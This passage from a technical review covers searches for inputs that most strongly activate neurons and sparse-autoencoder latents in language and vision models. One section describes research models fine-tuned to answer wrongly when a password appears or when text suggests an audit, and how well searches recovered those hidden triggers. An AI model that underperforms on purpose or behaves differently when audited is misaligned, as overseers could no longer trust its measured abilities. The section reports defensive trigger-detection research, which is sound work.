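EPO-Inpainting uses LLaDA, a text-diffusion model trained to restore masked tokens anywhere in a text using the words on both sides. Every 15 generations, EPO-Inpainting freezes the 25% of tokens with the highest activation and each of the others with a probability of 25%. LLaDA rewrites the rest, which is about 20 tokens in the 36-token prompts used in these tests.

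LLaDA uses the text on both sides of a token to predict it, which helps with two-token words. If an earlier edit has produced "red bis" and the latent is most active at "bis", the search keeps "bis", and LLaDA may well put "canna" in front of it to form "cannabis". A left-to-right model would have to choose the first half without using the second as context.

The freezing rule can lose the context that activates a latent, because the latent's activation at one token also depends on the tokens before it. If a latent becomes active at the full stop after a legal warning, the search keeps the full stop but may rewrite the warning.

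The extra calls add little to the total running time. Graham and colleagues measured 1.05 seconds for a generation of EPO, 0.55 seconds for a call to LLaDA and 6.8 seconds for a call to GPT-4o. Over 150 generations, LLaDA adds about 3.5% and GPT-4o at most 13%.

### Results on SAE latents

The benchmark's 205 latents come from Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B, but the published win rates cover only the 102 from Gemma. Graham and colleagues ran EPO three times per latent, starting from random web text. They then compared the methods' best prompts, counting only those with a cross-entropy between 3 and 9.

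The table gives the percentage of latents on which each method won. In one set of runs the target was the latent's highest activation at any token, and in the other it was its average activation over the whole prompt. Ties make up the remainder where the two percentages total less than 100.

| Comparison | Highest activation | Average activation |
|---|---|---|
| EPO-Inpainting against EPO | 60.0 to 37.0 | 53.5 to 46.5 |
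| EPO-Assist against EPO | 57.0 to 38.0 | 48.5 to 47.5 |
| EPO-Inpainting against EPO-Assist | 56.0 to 42.0 | 34.7 to 64.4 |
| EPO-Inpainting against dataset examples | 96.9 to 3.1 | 50.0 to 50.0 |
| GPT-4o alone against dataset examples | 17.3 to 81.3 | 26.3 to 73.7 |

For the highest activation, both extensions beat EPO slightly more often than they lost to it. EPO-Assist won 57 comparisons and lost 38, while EPO-Inpainting won 60 and lost 37. If the extensions were no better or worse than EPO, splits at least this uneven would occur about 6% and 3% of the time, respectively. The evidence is therefore somewhat stronger for EPO-Inpainting, but its lead over EPO-Assist could easily be chance.

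Most of the advantage disappears when the target is the average activation. EPO-Inpainting only tied with the dataset examples, while plain EPO beat them on 67% of latents. This is surprising because EPO-Inpainting uses each token's share of the target to decide what to freeze, and an average splits neatly into such shares. Graham and colleagues found that the average worked worse as a target, and they based their main results on the highest activation.

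They also divided each activation by the highest one recorded in a training corpus. Prompts averaged 3.8 times that maximum for EPO-Inpainting, 3.6 times for EPO-Assist and 3.1 times for EPO. These ratios are not fully reliable, because one dataset example reached 35 times the dataset maximum, which should be impossible. At least one recorded maximum must be wrong or come from a different kind of measurement. The win rates avoid this problem because both methods in a comparison share the same divisor.

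The fluency range also includes a lot of nonsense. Its upper limit, a cross-entropy of 9, is a perplexity of about 8,100, whereas Thompson and colleagues used a limit of about 400. The text "selection poker is. ALL predict JLO being the first m" has a published cross-entropy of 7.35, so it would count as fluent. Cross-entropy seems to be a good measure of fluency, since its ranking of 80 sentences had a correlation of 0.94 with that of five human raters. A stricter upper limit would make the comparison with dataset examples more convincing.

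Working alone, GPT-4o wrote prompts that averaged only 45% of the dataset maximum activation, even though Graham and colleagues gave it the top dataset examples and Neuronpedia's description of each latent. One latent's description was misleading, and GPT-4o followed it, while the EPO methods found that the latent responds mostly to the number 1. GPT-4o never saw how its own attempts scored, so this tests its ability to guess from examples rather than to search.

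GPT-4o did much better when the goal was easy to state in words. Another task was to rewrite one sentence of a short story so that a language model would predict a chosen next word. When given the word, GPT-4o beat EPO on 87.5% of the stories and EPO-Assist on 83.3%. EPO-Assist did not tell GPT-4o the word, but still beat EPO on 68.8%. It also took the shortcut of inserting the chosen word directly into the sentence less often, in two of 20 sampled stories compared with eight for EPO.

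The extensions help more when a latent has high vocabulary diversity, meaning that a wide range of words activates it. A latent for the word "off" has low diversity, and one for German text has high diversity. All three versions of EPO reached higher activations as diversity increased, with the steepest gains for the two extensions, while dataset examples and GPT-4o's prompts stayed low. *ContextBench* divides the latents into 27 small groups. The best method in each group reached, on average, about 2.6 times the dataset maximum for low diversity, 4.0 times for medium and 5.0 times for high. Choosing the best method inflates these figures, since some groups have only two latents, but the trend is clear.

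A likely reason is that when a latent has many triggers, a language model can put several related words in one fluent sentence and suggest words that EPO hasn't tried. If a single token activates the latent, EPO can find it without a language model.

It is unclear whether LLaDA's new text helps a search leave a local optimum because of its meaning or only because the change is large. EPO's restarts are also large changes and often leave the search stuck, which suggests that size alone is not enough. A direct test would replace the same 20 or so tokens with random ones and compare the results with LLaDA's.

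### A hidden password

Graham and colleagues also fine-tuned three copies of Gemma 2 2B to answer science questions wrongly whenever a password appeared ("flower", "blooming flower" or "lovely blooming flower"). EPO searched for text that made wrong answers more likely. It recovered the one-token password in 5.1% of cases, compared with 2.5% for GCG, and neither method recovered the longer ones. Part of a longer password does not make wrong answers more likely until the rest is in place.

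However, the score was not completely flat, because other texts also led to wrong answers, for example by adding a second question that confused the model. EPO could improve its score by moving towards these texts, but this brought it no closer to the password.

A language model would not necessarily solve this problem. It could easily turn "flower" into "blooming flower", but nothing in the search favors keeping "flower" in the first place. Graham and colleagues do not report password results for their two extensions.

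A more informative score did help on a related model, which answered wrongly when the text suggested that someone was auditing it. Searching for prompts that caused wrong answers never recovered such text. Graham and colleagues trained a probe, a direction in the model's activations that separates texts about audits from other texts, and used EPO to maximize the activation along it. The resulting prompts caused wrong answers nearly 100% of the time. But training the probe required examples of the trigger, which someone searching for an unknown trigger would not have.

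### Proposing concepts for vision neurons

For a vision neuron, a language model can propose every candidate. It writes a description, an image generator produces an image from it, and the neuron's activation on that image is the score. The language model then receives the score and writes a new description.

*A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent* (Rott Shaham, Schwettmann and colleagues, 2024) describes such a system, MAIA, built around GPT-4V, a language model that can also read images. MAIA often begins with the 15 ImageNet pictures that activate the neuron most. It then writes small programs that draw new pictures with Stable Diffusion, edit existing ones and measure the neuron's activations. In one experiment, it compared a bow tie on a pet with a bow tie on a child to see whether the neuron's response depended on the wearer.

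MAIA keeps a log of experiments instead of a population. GPT-4V chooses what to record and what to try next, and it doesn't have to continue from the highest-scoring picture. MAIA's goal is to describe the neuron rather than maximize its activation, so a picture that fails to activate the neuron can be as informative as one that succeeds.

Rott Shaham and colleagues tested the descriptions by having GPT-4 write prompts for images, some that should excite the neuron and some unrelated, and measuring the neuron's responses to the images. MAIA's descriptions predicted activations better than those of MILAN, an earlier program that only labels dataset images, and often about as well as human experts' descriptions. They also made artificial neurons with known triggers, for which human judges preferred MAIA's labels to MILAN's in 73% of comparisons and to the experts' in 53%.

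Removing either the dataset images or the image generator made the descriptions less accurate, while replacing the generator, Stable Diffusion, with DALL-E 3 improved them. Stable Diffusion sometimes failed to draw what the prompt described, so a low activation can mean either that the concept was wrong or that the image didn't show it.

Rott Shaham and colleagues warn that MAIA can also settle on a hypothesis too early and interpret later results as supporting it. This resembles premature convergence in an evolutionary search, except that MAIA follows a single line of inquiry instead of maintaining a population. As a partial remedy, MAIA can use a new instance of GPT-4V, without access to the earlier experiments, to describe the images.

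*Beyond Top Activations* (2025) reports a rerun of MAIA with GPT-4o that produced no description on the first attempt for about 10 neurons from one network and 20 from another. *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (2025) describes SAIA, a successor to MAIA with much the same tools. *AnyBottle* (2026) applies MAIA to SAE latents in vision models and stops it after 25 rounds, with one to three prompts or edits recommended per experiment. At one experiment per round, that is at most 75 candidates, compared with the 10,000 pictures in an XDream search.

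The program in *LINE* (2026) comes closer to using a population. It first scores a neuron on 50 images from each of 1,000 classes and records the results on a scoreboard. A language model reads the scored concepts and proposes a new one. The program tests the neuron on generated pictures of the new concept, then adds the concept to the scoreboard. The language model also writes a more general description based on the top three concepts. The scoreboard lets the program return to an earlier concept, but concepts do not compete for a fixed number of places on it, as candidates do in a genetic algorithm.

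*DEXTER* (Carnemolla, Pennisi and colleagues, 2025) uses gradients to choose the words of a prompt. BERT, a language model that fills in blanks, completes a short template. Stable Diffusion generates an image from the completed prompt, and an image classifier scores it. The gradient of the score passes back through all three networks to a few trainable vectors in front of the template. These vectors influence which words BERT chooses, and they are the only part DEXTER adjusts. DEXTER keeps one prompt at a time.

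The method stores one good word for each blank and makes BERT more likely to use it again. It chooses that word by averaging each candidate's scores over every time BERT has used it, which reduces the effect of a single picture that scored high by chance. A word that has appeared only once is still judged on one score.

Carnemolla and colleagues tested the effect of this memory by generating 100 pictures for each of 30 target classes. With prompts of several words, an average of 75 pictures per class activated the target class with the memory and 12 without it. Using the class name as the prompt, with no search, produced 65. Nearly all of the improvement over the class name came from the 15 classes for which the classifier relied on something incidental that the name did not describe, such as the background. The average for these classes rose from 43 to 63, while the average for the other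 15 rose from 86 to 88.

In *Letting the neural code speak*, Lad, Franke and colleagues (2026) tried a single proposal without further search. They studied 438 neurons from monkey V1 and 205 from V4. For each neuron, networks trained to predict its response ranked 1.2 million photographs by predicted response. Google's Gemini 3.0 Pro read captions of the top 15 and bottom 15 and wrote a description. An image generator then drew new pictures from that description.

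For 96.1% of the V4 neurons, the new pictures drove the predicted response above the 95th percentile for photographs. Random photographs did so for about 10% of the neurons. This is good evidence that the descriptions capture something the neurons respond to, but about 60,000 of the 1.2 million photographs lie above that threshold, so a picture can pass this test and still fall far short of the maximum. The pictures have been scored only by the networks, so the real neurons' responses to them are unknown.

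| Method | What it keeps | Source of the next candidate |
|---|---|---|
| MAIA | Log of experiments | GPT-4V |
| *LINE* | Scoreboard of concepts | Language model |
| DEXTER | One prompt, plus a remembered word for each blank | Gradient |
| Lad and colleagues | One description | No further candidates |

### A population of image prompts

Buchnick, Shamsian and colleagues (2026), in *PromptEvolver*, use a true population. Their target is a picture, and the search looks for a prompt that makes an image generator reproduce it. The score is therefore image similarity, not a neuron's activation:

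$$s(p)=\frac{1}{3}\sum_{k=1}^{3}\mathrm{sim}(I,\hat I_k)$$

where $I$ is the target picture and $\hat I_1,\hat I_2,\hat I_3$ are three pictures generated from prompt $p$. The search works as follows:

1. Show the target to Qwen3-VL, a language model that reads images, and ask for ten varied prompts. Score them.
2. Choose each of two parents by a tournament of two.
3. Give Qwen3-VL both parents and the target. It keeps what the prompts agree on, checks their differences against the target, and combines the more accurate parts into a child.
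4. With a probability of 10%, ask Qwen3-VL to compare the child with the target and make one to three corrections.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until there are ten children, and score them.
6. Keep the best ten of the 20 parents and children.
7. After five generations, return the prompt with the highest score.

A run scores 60 prompts and generates 180 pictures. On average, only five of the 50 children receive a mutation, so crossover produces most of the changes. In XDream, by contrast, recombination was not essential. The difference makes sense because XDream mixes codes blindly, while Qwen3-VL is shown the target and can correct mistakes in both parents as it combines the two.

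A surviving prompt keeps its recorded score, and no new pictures are generated from it. A prompt that scored high by luck can therefore stay in the population, although averaging over three pictures makes a lucky score less likely.

Buchnick and colleagues compared the search with having Qwen3-VL write the same number of prompts, 60, at once and keeping the best. This single batch matched or beat most earlier methods. Evolution did better than the batch on 455 of 500 pictures when CLIP similarity was used both to guide the search and to compare the results. People preferred the evolved result in 521 of 956 comparisons, or 54.5%, so the visible improvement was much smaller than the CLIP results suggest. On all five datasets, evolving for CLIP also gave slightly lower scores than the single batch on DreamSim, a different measure of image similarity.

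The settings made little difference. Raising the mutation rate from 10% to 50% increased CLIP similarity from 0.829 to 0.834, and giving Qwen3-VL much simpler instructions lowered it by about 0.01.

PromptEvolver is slow, taking 381 seconds for 60 prompts, or more than six seconds per prompt. EPO scored about 77,000 prompts in 200 seconds. The hardware and tasks differ, and PromptEvolver also has to generate images, but the gap is so large that PromptEvolver still counts as slow. Zheng and Fang raise the same objection to searches that call a language model for every candidate, because so many calls limit how much they can explore. The two extensions of EPO reduce this problem by calling a language model only occasionally.

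PromptEvolver's selection step would need little change to work on a neuron, since the activation could replace the similarity score. Crossover and mutation are harder to adapt because both rely on the target picture, which a neuron does not have. Qwen3-VL could instead see the pictures that each parent produced, together with their activations. Buchnick and colleagues found no benefit from showing it the parents' pictures, but it could already see the target, so the parents' pictures might be more useful when there is no target. Any test on neurons should also include a batch of 60 prompts written at once, since that was PromptEvolver's strongest competitor.

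## Beam search over combinations of named concepts

A search over a language model's suggestions can't be exhaustive, because nobody can list everything the model might propose. Combinations of concepts from a fixed list can be counted, however, and in 2025 two researchers found a way to compute the best one exactly. Their results show how often beam search, the usual method, misses it.

The search scores candidate logical formulas, such as "water AND NOT blue", by their overlap with the places where the neuron is active. The score counts all active places equally, however strongly the neuron responded there, so the winning formula may not describe the input that activates the neuron most.

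### Overlap as the score

A convolutional network, a common kind of image classifier, computes each neuron's activation at many positions in a picture. The experimenter sets a threshold and counts every region above it as active. If $M$ is the set of active regions and $F$ is the set of regions whose labels make a formula true, their intersection over union (IoU) is

$$\mathrm{IoU}=\frac{|M\cap F|}{|M\cup F|}$$

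The IoU is 1 if the two sets coincide and 0 if they have nothing in common.

Suppose a neuron is active in 100 regions, and every region with the label "river" also has the label "water".

| Formula | Active regions covered | Inactive regions covered | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| river | 40 | 10 | 40/110 = 0.36 |
| water | 60 | 90 | 60/190 = 0.32 |
| water AND NOT blue | 58 | 22 | 58/122 = 0.48 |

A beam of width 1 keeps "river" after the first step and never reaches the best formula. Adding "AND NOT blue" to "river" can at best remove the ten inactive regions, which gives 40/100 = 0.40. The formula "(river OR water) AND NOT blue" covers the same regions as the best formula, but the beam drops "river OR water" because it covers the same regions as "water" and scores only 0.32. A beam of width 2 keeps both "river" and "water" and finds the best formula at the next step. The decoy tokens described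 earlier cause the same problem.

### The original search

Mu and Andreas (2020), in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, introduced this method. They studied the last convolutional layer of ResNet-18, a network trained to recognize types of scene, which has 512 neurons. Their pictures had labels for 1,105 scenes, objects, parts and colours, and the regions were single pixels. For each neuron, they set the threshold so that 0.5% of all pixels counted as active. The search then runs as follows:

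1. Score every concept on its own and keep the ten best.
2. Extend each of the ten with every other concept, using AND, OR and AND NOT.
3. Score the new formulas and keep the ten best.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the formulas reach the maximum length.

For one neuron, the search found "(water OR river) AND NOT blue". Another neuron looked like a bullring detector when the search allowed only single concepts, but the IoU was just 0.05. With ten concepts, the IoU rose to 0.17, and the formula included pitches, courts and baseball fields but excluded football fields. The neuron apparently responds to sports grounds in general.

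Over the whole layer, the average IoU rose from 0.059 with one concept to 0.099 with ten. Part of this rise is automatic, because the short formulas remain candidates when longer ones are allowed, so the best possible score can't fall. Scoring the chosen formulas on new pictures would show how much of the gain is real.

The search's score of 0.099 is far better than the 0.005 that a formula true everywhere would get, which is the share of pixels that are active. But the match is still loose. *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* (La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco, 2023) reports an average IoU of 0.08 for formulas of three concepts. The formulas covered 15% of a neuron's active area on average, and the neuron was active in 18% of the area that its formula covered.

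Mu and Andreas also found a neuron whose formula was "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape". These things have little in common except vertical rails, for which the collection had no label. A language model that proposes concepts freely could suggest "vertical rails". *CoSy* (2024), which evaluates methods for describing neurons in words, notes that Mu and Andreas's method mainly suits convolutional networks.

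Mu and Andreas adapted this method to a network that judges whether one sentence follows from another or contradicts it. Each of 10,000 sentence pairs counts as a single region, and a concept can be a word in either sentence. One neuron matched pairs whose second sentence contained "eating", "sitting" or "sleeping", with an IoU of 0.24.

### Skipping formulas that cannot win

Scoring a formula is slow because the program compares the labels and activations of every pixel in the collection. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks by Leveraging Intrinsic Methods* (2024), La Rosa's thesis, identifies these repeated operations on huge arrays as the bottleneck. La Rosa and colleagues reduced the number of these operations by using an upper bound, a quickly computed value that a formula's IoU cannot exceed. The search sorts the new formulas by this bound and scores them from highest to lowest. It stops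 scoring when the next formula's bound is too low for it to enter the beam.

The bound combines the largest possible overlap with the smallest possible area. Let $a$ and $b$ be the numbers of active regions that two formulas cover. Their combination can cover at most

- $\min(a+b,\,|M|)$ active regions with OR,
- $\min(a,\,b)$ with AND,
- $\min(a,\,|M|-b)$ with AND NOT.

In the example, "river" covers 40 active regions, so "river AND water" can't score above 40/100 = 0.40. If the search keeps only one formula and has already found one that scores 0.48, it can discard "river AND water" without looking at any pixels. The formula "river OR water" could cover all 100 active regions if the two concepts never overlapped there, and it must cover at least 150 regions in total because "water" alone does. Its bound is therefore 100/150 = 0.67, which is above 0.48, so the search has to compute the true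 score, 0.32.

To estimate the total area more closely, La Rosa and colleagues stored two rectangles for each concept in each picture. One encloses the whole concept, and the other is the largest that fits inside it. If the outer rectangles of two concepts don't overlap, the concepts don't either, so the area of their OR is the sum of their areas.

On 100 neurons, plain beam search scored an average of 39,656 formulas per neuron. The average fell to 5,990 with the bound but without its area estimate, and to 129 with the full bound. The standard deviation with the full bound was 712, which means that at least one neuron needed about 4,000 formulas. The time per neuron fell from more than an hour to less than two minutes.

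The bound never underestimates a score, so the faster search returns the same answer as a plain beam search of the same width, including any mistakes. For example, if the beam drops "water" in the first round, the bound cannot restore it in the second.

### Formulas for weaker activations

La Rosa and colleagues used the time saved to look beyond the strongest 0.5% of activations. They divided each neuron's nonzero activations into five ranges with a clustering algorithm and ran a separate search for each range. The table shows the average IoU in ResNet-18 and how often the search returned what they call a default formula.

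| Activation range | Average IoU | Default formulas |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (weakest) | 0.27 | 93% |
| 2 | 0.15 | 37% |
| 3 | 0.12 | 1% |
| 4 | 0.10 | 0% |
| 5 (strongest) | 0.09 | 0% |

Default formulas are unions of common colours and backgrounds, such as "black OR blue OR grey", and the same few recur across neurons. La Rosa and colleagues also found these formulas in every range of untrained networks, which have learned nothing. The highest scores in the table therefore belong to the least informative formulas. Scores from different ranges aren't comparable, because a formula that is true everywhere scores the share of all pixels that fall in the range. If a range held a quarter of all pixels, that formula would score 0.25.

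In the stronger ranges, the formulas often became more specific as activation rose. One neuron matched streets in increasingly specific settings. Another matched windmills, closets and amusement parks in different ranges, so a search limited to the top 0.5% would have missed most of what it responds to.

### Computing the true optimum

La Rosa and Gilpin (2025), in *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons*, replaced the beam with a search that provably returns the highest-scoring formula. Their largest collection, Broden, has 1,198 concepts. There are about 15 billion ways to write a formula with three of them, many of them equivalent. Plain beam search took about 0.11 seconds per formula, and at that speed, scoring all 15 billion would take more than 50 years per neuron. (The paper's own estimate of 400 million hours seems to multiply the time per formula by the number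 of single comparisons.)

The exact search discards an unfinished formula only if nothing built from it could score higher than the best formula found so far. "Water" scores less than "river", but adding an AND NOT term could in principle remove all 90 of its inactive regions and leave a score of 60/100 = 0.60. That is higher than any score found so far, so the search keeps "water".

For a formula that continues with OR, the bound very generously assumes that the next concepts have the largest overlaps, all cover different active regions, and add no inactive ones. To tighten the bounds, La Rosa and Gilpin separate regions with one label from regions with several. The effect of combining concepts on a region with one label is known exactly. OR keeps the region, AND with another concept removes it, and AND NOT with another concept keeps it. If 20 of the inactive water regions have no other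 label, AND NOT can never remove them, and the bound falls from 0.60 to 60/120 = 0.50.

The search keeps a list of formulas, sorted by upper bound, and works through it as follows:

1. Compute bounds for everything that could be built from each single concept.
2. Take the entry with the highest upper bound. If that bound came from totals over the whole collection, recompute it picture by picture and put the entry back.
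3. If the formula can still grow, extend it with every concept and connective, and add the results to the list.
4. If it is complete, compute its exact IoU. Use the exact numbers to tighten the bounds of other formulas that share its first part.
5. Discard every entry whose upper bound is below a score that another entry is certain to reach.
6. Return to step 2 until the list is empty.

Step 2 uses two kinds of bound because totals across pictures are quick to compute but imprecise. Suppose two pictures have 50 active regions each, and concepts A and B each cover all 50 in the first picture and none in the second. The totals allow "A OR B" to cover all 100 active regions, but counting each picture separately limits it to 50.

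On ResNet-18 with Broden, the search computed bounds for about 128 million formulas per neuron and exact scores for only 47. La Rosa and Gilpin prove that a formula's upper bound never falls below its true score, so the search can't discard the highest-scoring formula. The guarantee covers formulas that add one concept at a time and use each concept once. La Rosa and Gilpin set the maximum length at three.

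### How often beam search misses the optimum

La Rosa and Gilpin compared the exact answers with those from a beam search of width 5. Their count of non-optimal results includes some formulas that tie with the optimum but connect the same concepts differently. The table separates these ties from formulas that score lower. The average scores are for neurons where the two searches disagreed.

| Network | Activations | Different formula | Lower IoU | Average IoU, beam | Average IoU, optimum |
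|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | Top 0.5% | 9% | 7% | 0.073 | 0.077 |
| AlexNet | Top 0.5% | 23% | 23% | 0.046 | 0.049 |
| DenseNet-161 | Top 0.5% | 39% | 28% | 0.039 | 0.041 |
| DenseNet-161 | Strongest of five ranges | 33% | 31% | – | – |

These results all come from Broden, where labels often overlap. When labels never overlap, AND always gives an empty result and AND NOT changes nothing, so the search only has to choose which concepts to join with OR.

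The loss in score is small. Where the formulas differ, the optimal formula scores about 5 to 7% higher on average. Averaged over all the neurons in a layer, the difference is roughly 0.001 or less, but individual neurons vary much more.

| Neuron | Beam search | IoU | Optimum | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet 45 | (house AND NOT manufactured home) OR roof | 0.1632 | (house AND NOT outdoor garage) OR roof | 0.1633 |
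| ResNet 39 | (bed AND NOT black) OR pillow | 0.0435 | pillow OR pool table OR swimming pool | 0.0466 |
| ResNet 56 | (table AND dining room) OR lamp | 0.0451 | (table OR chair) AND dining room | 0.0508 |
| AlexNet 2 | (floor AND yellow) OR ballroom | 0.0426 | (yellow OR airport terminal) AND floor | 0.0525 |

The change for ResNet neuron 45 is trivial. For neuron 39, the description changes from one of bedding to one that includes pools and pool tables, but the gain is only 0.003. This suggests that quite different formulas fit this neuron about equally well.

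La Rosa and Gilpin publish the first nine disagreements for each network, 27 in all. In 11 of them, the optimum has the form "(A OR B) AND C", as it does for ResNet neuron 56. Tables and chairs appear in many rooms where that neuron is inactive, so "table OR chair" probably scores poorly until "AND dining room" removes those rooms. The beam has to keep the pair long enough to add the third concept. In another nine, the optimum has the form "(A AND B) OR C", and "A AND B" may cover too little of the active area to stay in the beam.

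The higher error rates partly reflect neurons that no formula describes well. La Rosa and Gilpin treat an IoU below 0.04 as uninterpretable. Even the optimal formula scores below this threshold for seven of the nine DenseNet examples and four of the nine AlexNet examples, but for none of the ResNet examples. DenseNet has the most errors, but probably the smallest share of errors that would matter to someone reading the formulas.

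Formulas with the same IoU can still differ in how much they mislead a reader. For one neuron, beam search returned "(ball pit OR flower) AND NOT dining room", which suggests that the neuron ignores ball pits in dining rooms, although the collection contains no such scene. The exact search returned "(flower AND NOT dining room) OR ball pit", which does not suggest this. La Rosa and Gilpin present the difference as an advantage of their method, but the two formulas have the same IoU, so the method's guarantee does not ensure that it will always return the better wording.

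The evidence on activation ranges is thin. In DenseNet, the share of errors in which beam search found the right concepts but connected them wrongly rose from 0 to 25% with the wider range. La Rosa and Gilpin suggest that wider ranges make precise formulas harder for beam search to find. But they tested only 50 neurons in that range, and 25% of the errors is about four neurons.

### Running times and wider beams

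The bounds for combining two formulas can also guide an ordinary beam search. The table gives the running time in seconds per neuron for ResNet-18 on one GPU, again with a beam of width 5 and formulas of up to three concepts.

| Collection | Concepts | Plain beam | Beam with 2023 bound | Beam with 2025 bounds | Exact search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes | 25, no overlap | 2.8 | 10.4 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
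| ADE20K | 847, no overlap | 450 | 38 | 12 | 91 |
| Broden | 1,198, with overlap | 5,929 | 102 | 123 | 5,768 |

The exact search takes about as long as plain beam search on Broden and much less time on the other two collections, so there is little reason to use plain beam search. The main alternative to the exact search is a beam search guided by bounds. For all 512 neurons in the ResNet layer, the exact search on Broden would take about 34 days, compared with 15 hours for the beam search with the 2023 bound.

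The exact search is slowest when many formulas score about equally, which is typical of neurons that no formula fits. La Rosa and Gilpin therefore suggest running beam search first and using the exact search only on neurons that seem interpretable. They also expect the exact search to be slow on sentence data like that of Mu and Andreas, where almost every example has several labels and few of the quantities are exact.

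The published results don't show whether a wider beam would have been enough. La Rosa and Gilpin ran beams of 10 and 20 but reported only the times, and only for ADE20K, where labels don't overlap. Widening the beam from 5 to 20 raised the time per neuron from 0.17 to 0.20 minutes with their bounds, and from 0.62 to 2.84 minutes with the 2023 bound. The original search used a width of 10, so its error rate is also unknown.

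The exact answers make this easy to check. For each optimum the beam missed, one could look up how its first concept ranked among single concepts and how its first pair ranked among all the pairs the beam tried. If "table OR chair" ranked eighth, a beam of 10 would have kept it, but if it ranked eight-hundredth, widening the beam would be a poor substitute for the exact search.

### Concepts for a game-playing agent

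Jiang, Huang and Zuo (2025), in *Compositional Concept-Based Neuron-Level Explanations for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, applied the method to networks that had learned by trial and error to play blackjack and to land a simulated spacecraft. The spacecraft's state consists of unlabeled numbers such as height and speed, so the researchers divided each continuous variable into four intervals, cutting where the agent's estimate of its future reward changed most. An interval such as "falling fast" can then be used as a concept, just as "water" is. The search used a beam of 10 and formulas of up to five concepts.

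The scores are far higher than for pictures. One neuron matched "left leg touching the ground AND right leg touching the ground" with an IoU of 0.98, and a blackjack neuron matched hands of 17 to 21 with an IoU of 0.92. The inputs are simpler, but the threshold also differs, since any activation above zero counts as active. A neuron that is active in 95% of states would score 0.95 with a formula that is always true. Jiang and colleagues excluded neurons active in fewer than 5% of states but describe no filter for neurons that are almost always active.

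Their highest-scoring example, at 0.999, is a neuron they interpret as a detector of high-energy states, meaning great height or speed. But its formula also holds for a slow sideways drift whenever the right leg is off the ground, which probably describes much of an ordinary flight.

They also tested some formulas by changing the input. One neuron's formula depended mainly on the spacecraft being to the right of the landing pad. When they moved the craft to the left, the neuron switched off and the agent fired its main engine instead of the left one. This supports the formula as a description of when the neuron is active. It is weaker evidence that the neuron caused the agent to switch engines, because moving the craft also changes the input to every other neuron.

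## What a winning input shows about the neuron

A search can miss the strongest input, as beam search does when it drops "table OR chair" too early. Even if it finds that input, the experimenter may still misunderstand the neuron. Better selection rules help only with the first error. They may make the second worse, because a stronger optimizer can push further towards inputs that the neuron would never normally receive.

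### The best picture a generator can draw

A search over image codes finds the best code $c$ for a particular generator $G$, and

$$\max_c f(G(c))\;\le\;\max_x f(x)$$

The winner is the best picture that $G$ can produce, so another generator may produce a different winner. In their 2026 experiments on macaques, Wang and Ponce ran two searches at once on the same recording site. One used DeePSiM, which mostly produces textures without whole objects. The other used BigGAN, which produces realistic objects and cannot easily produce anything else. Each search had its own CMA-ES optimizer and started from 30 codes. The monkeys saw the pictures from both searches mixed together. They ran 170 paired searches and kept 154 after excluding short or unstable sessions.

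| Area | DeePSiM searches that succeeded | BigGAN searches that succeeded | Stronger pictures at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| V1 | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 | DeePSiM |
| V4 | 37 of 38 | 20 of 38 | DeePSiM |
| Posterior IT | 67 of 106 | 65 of 106 | No significant difference |

BigGAN's first pictures evoked more firing than DeePSiM's in all three areas, so a bad start does not explain why BigGAN failed in V1. In V1 and V4, the DeePSiM search caught up within a few generations. A laboratory that had only BigGAN might have concluded that V1 sites were nearly impossible to optimize for.

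In posterior IT, a winning image can suggest a more complex feature than the one driving the response. At one site, the BigGAN search ended with a bird-like creature on grass and the DeePSiM search with a brown curved surface, and both evoked about the same firing rate. The bird's neck has a similar curved edge, so the curve is a better guess than the bird for what the site responds to. Someone who saw only the BigGAN image might mistake the site for a bird detector.

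Wang and Ponce argue that this is typical, and that IT neurons respond to local features that can appear in very different pictures. The evidence is statistically clear across all sites but weak for any single site. They measured the similarity between the two winners from each site using the late activations of an image classifier. The average was 0.414 for winners from the same site and 0.397 for winners from different sites, with standard deviations of about 0.08. If these values are normally distributed, two winners from the same site are more alike than a random mismatched pair only about 56% of the time. Some sites may therefore respond to two unrelated things, with each generator happening to find a different one.

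The time window used for scoring also matters. In posterior IT, DeePSiM's pictures evoked more firing between 50 and 90 milliseconds after they appeared, and BigGAN's evoked more from 110 milliseconds onwards. The score averaged firing from 50 to 200 milliseconds, which hid this difference. A search scored only on late firing might have favoured objects.

Artificial networks are a poor guide to which generator suits a brain area. DeePSiM produced higher activations than BigGAN in every network layer that Wang and Ponce tested, including the final layer, whose units represent object classes. Wang and Ponce caution that the two generators differ in design and training as well as in the images they produce, so the results do not show which difference affects the neurons' responses.

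The choice of generator may also explain a result in people. Gu, Jamison and colleagues (2023), in *Human brain responses are modulated when exposed to optimized natural images*, used models of the visual brain to find pictures that should strongly activate each of three areas. For each area, they chose 40 of 72,000 photographs and generated 40 pictures with BigGAN, then showed them to six new people in a scanner. The two kinds of picture worked equally well in the areas that respond to faces and bodies, but photographs worked better in the area that responds to written words. BigGAN was trained on photographs of objects and probably draws legible words badly.

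### Confident labels for meaningless pictures

Without a generator, a search can leave recognizable pictures behind altogether. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014), in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, evolved pictures for all 1,000 classes of an ImageNet classifier at once, using a method called MAP-Elites. It keeps an archive with the best picture so far for each class and repeats three steps:

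1. Pick a random picture from the archive and mutate it.
2. Run the classifier once, which gives the new picture's score for every class.
3. Put the new picture in the archive for each class in which it beats the current champion.

An image that at first scores poorly as a starfish can later become the best image found for another class, so the search for one class can supply starting points for the others.

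They tried two ways of describing a picture. The first was a list of pixel values, which produced pictures that looked like television static. After 20,000 generations the network's median confidence over the 1,000 classes was only 22%, but it was at least 99% confident for 45 of them. The second was a separate small network that computes each pixel's colour from its position, which favours symmetry and repetition. It reached a median of 88% in 5,000 generations, about the same as for real photographs. People could not recognize most of these pictures either. The encoding does not explain this, because users of the website PicBreeder had used it to breed recognizable pictures by choosing the ones they liked.

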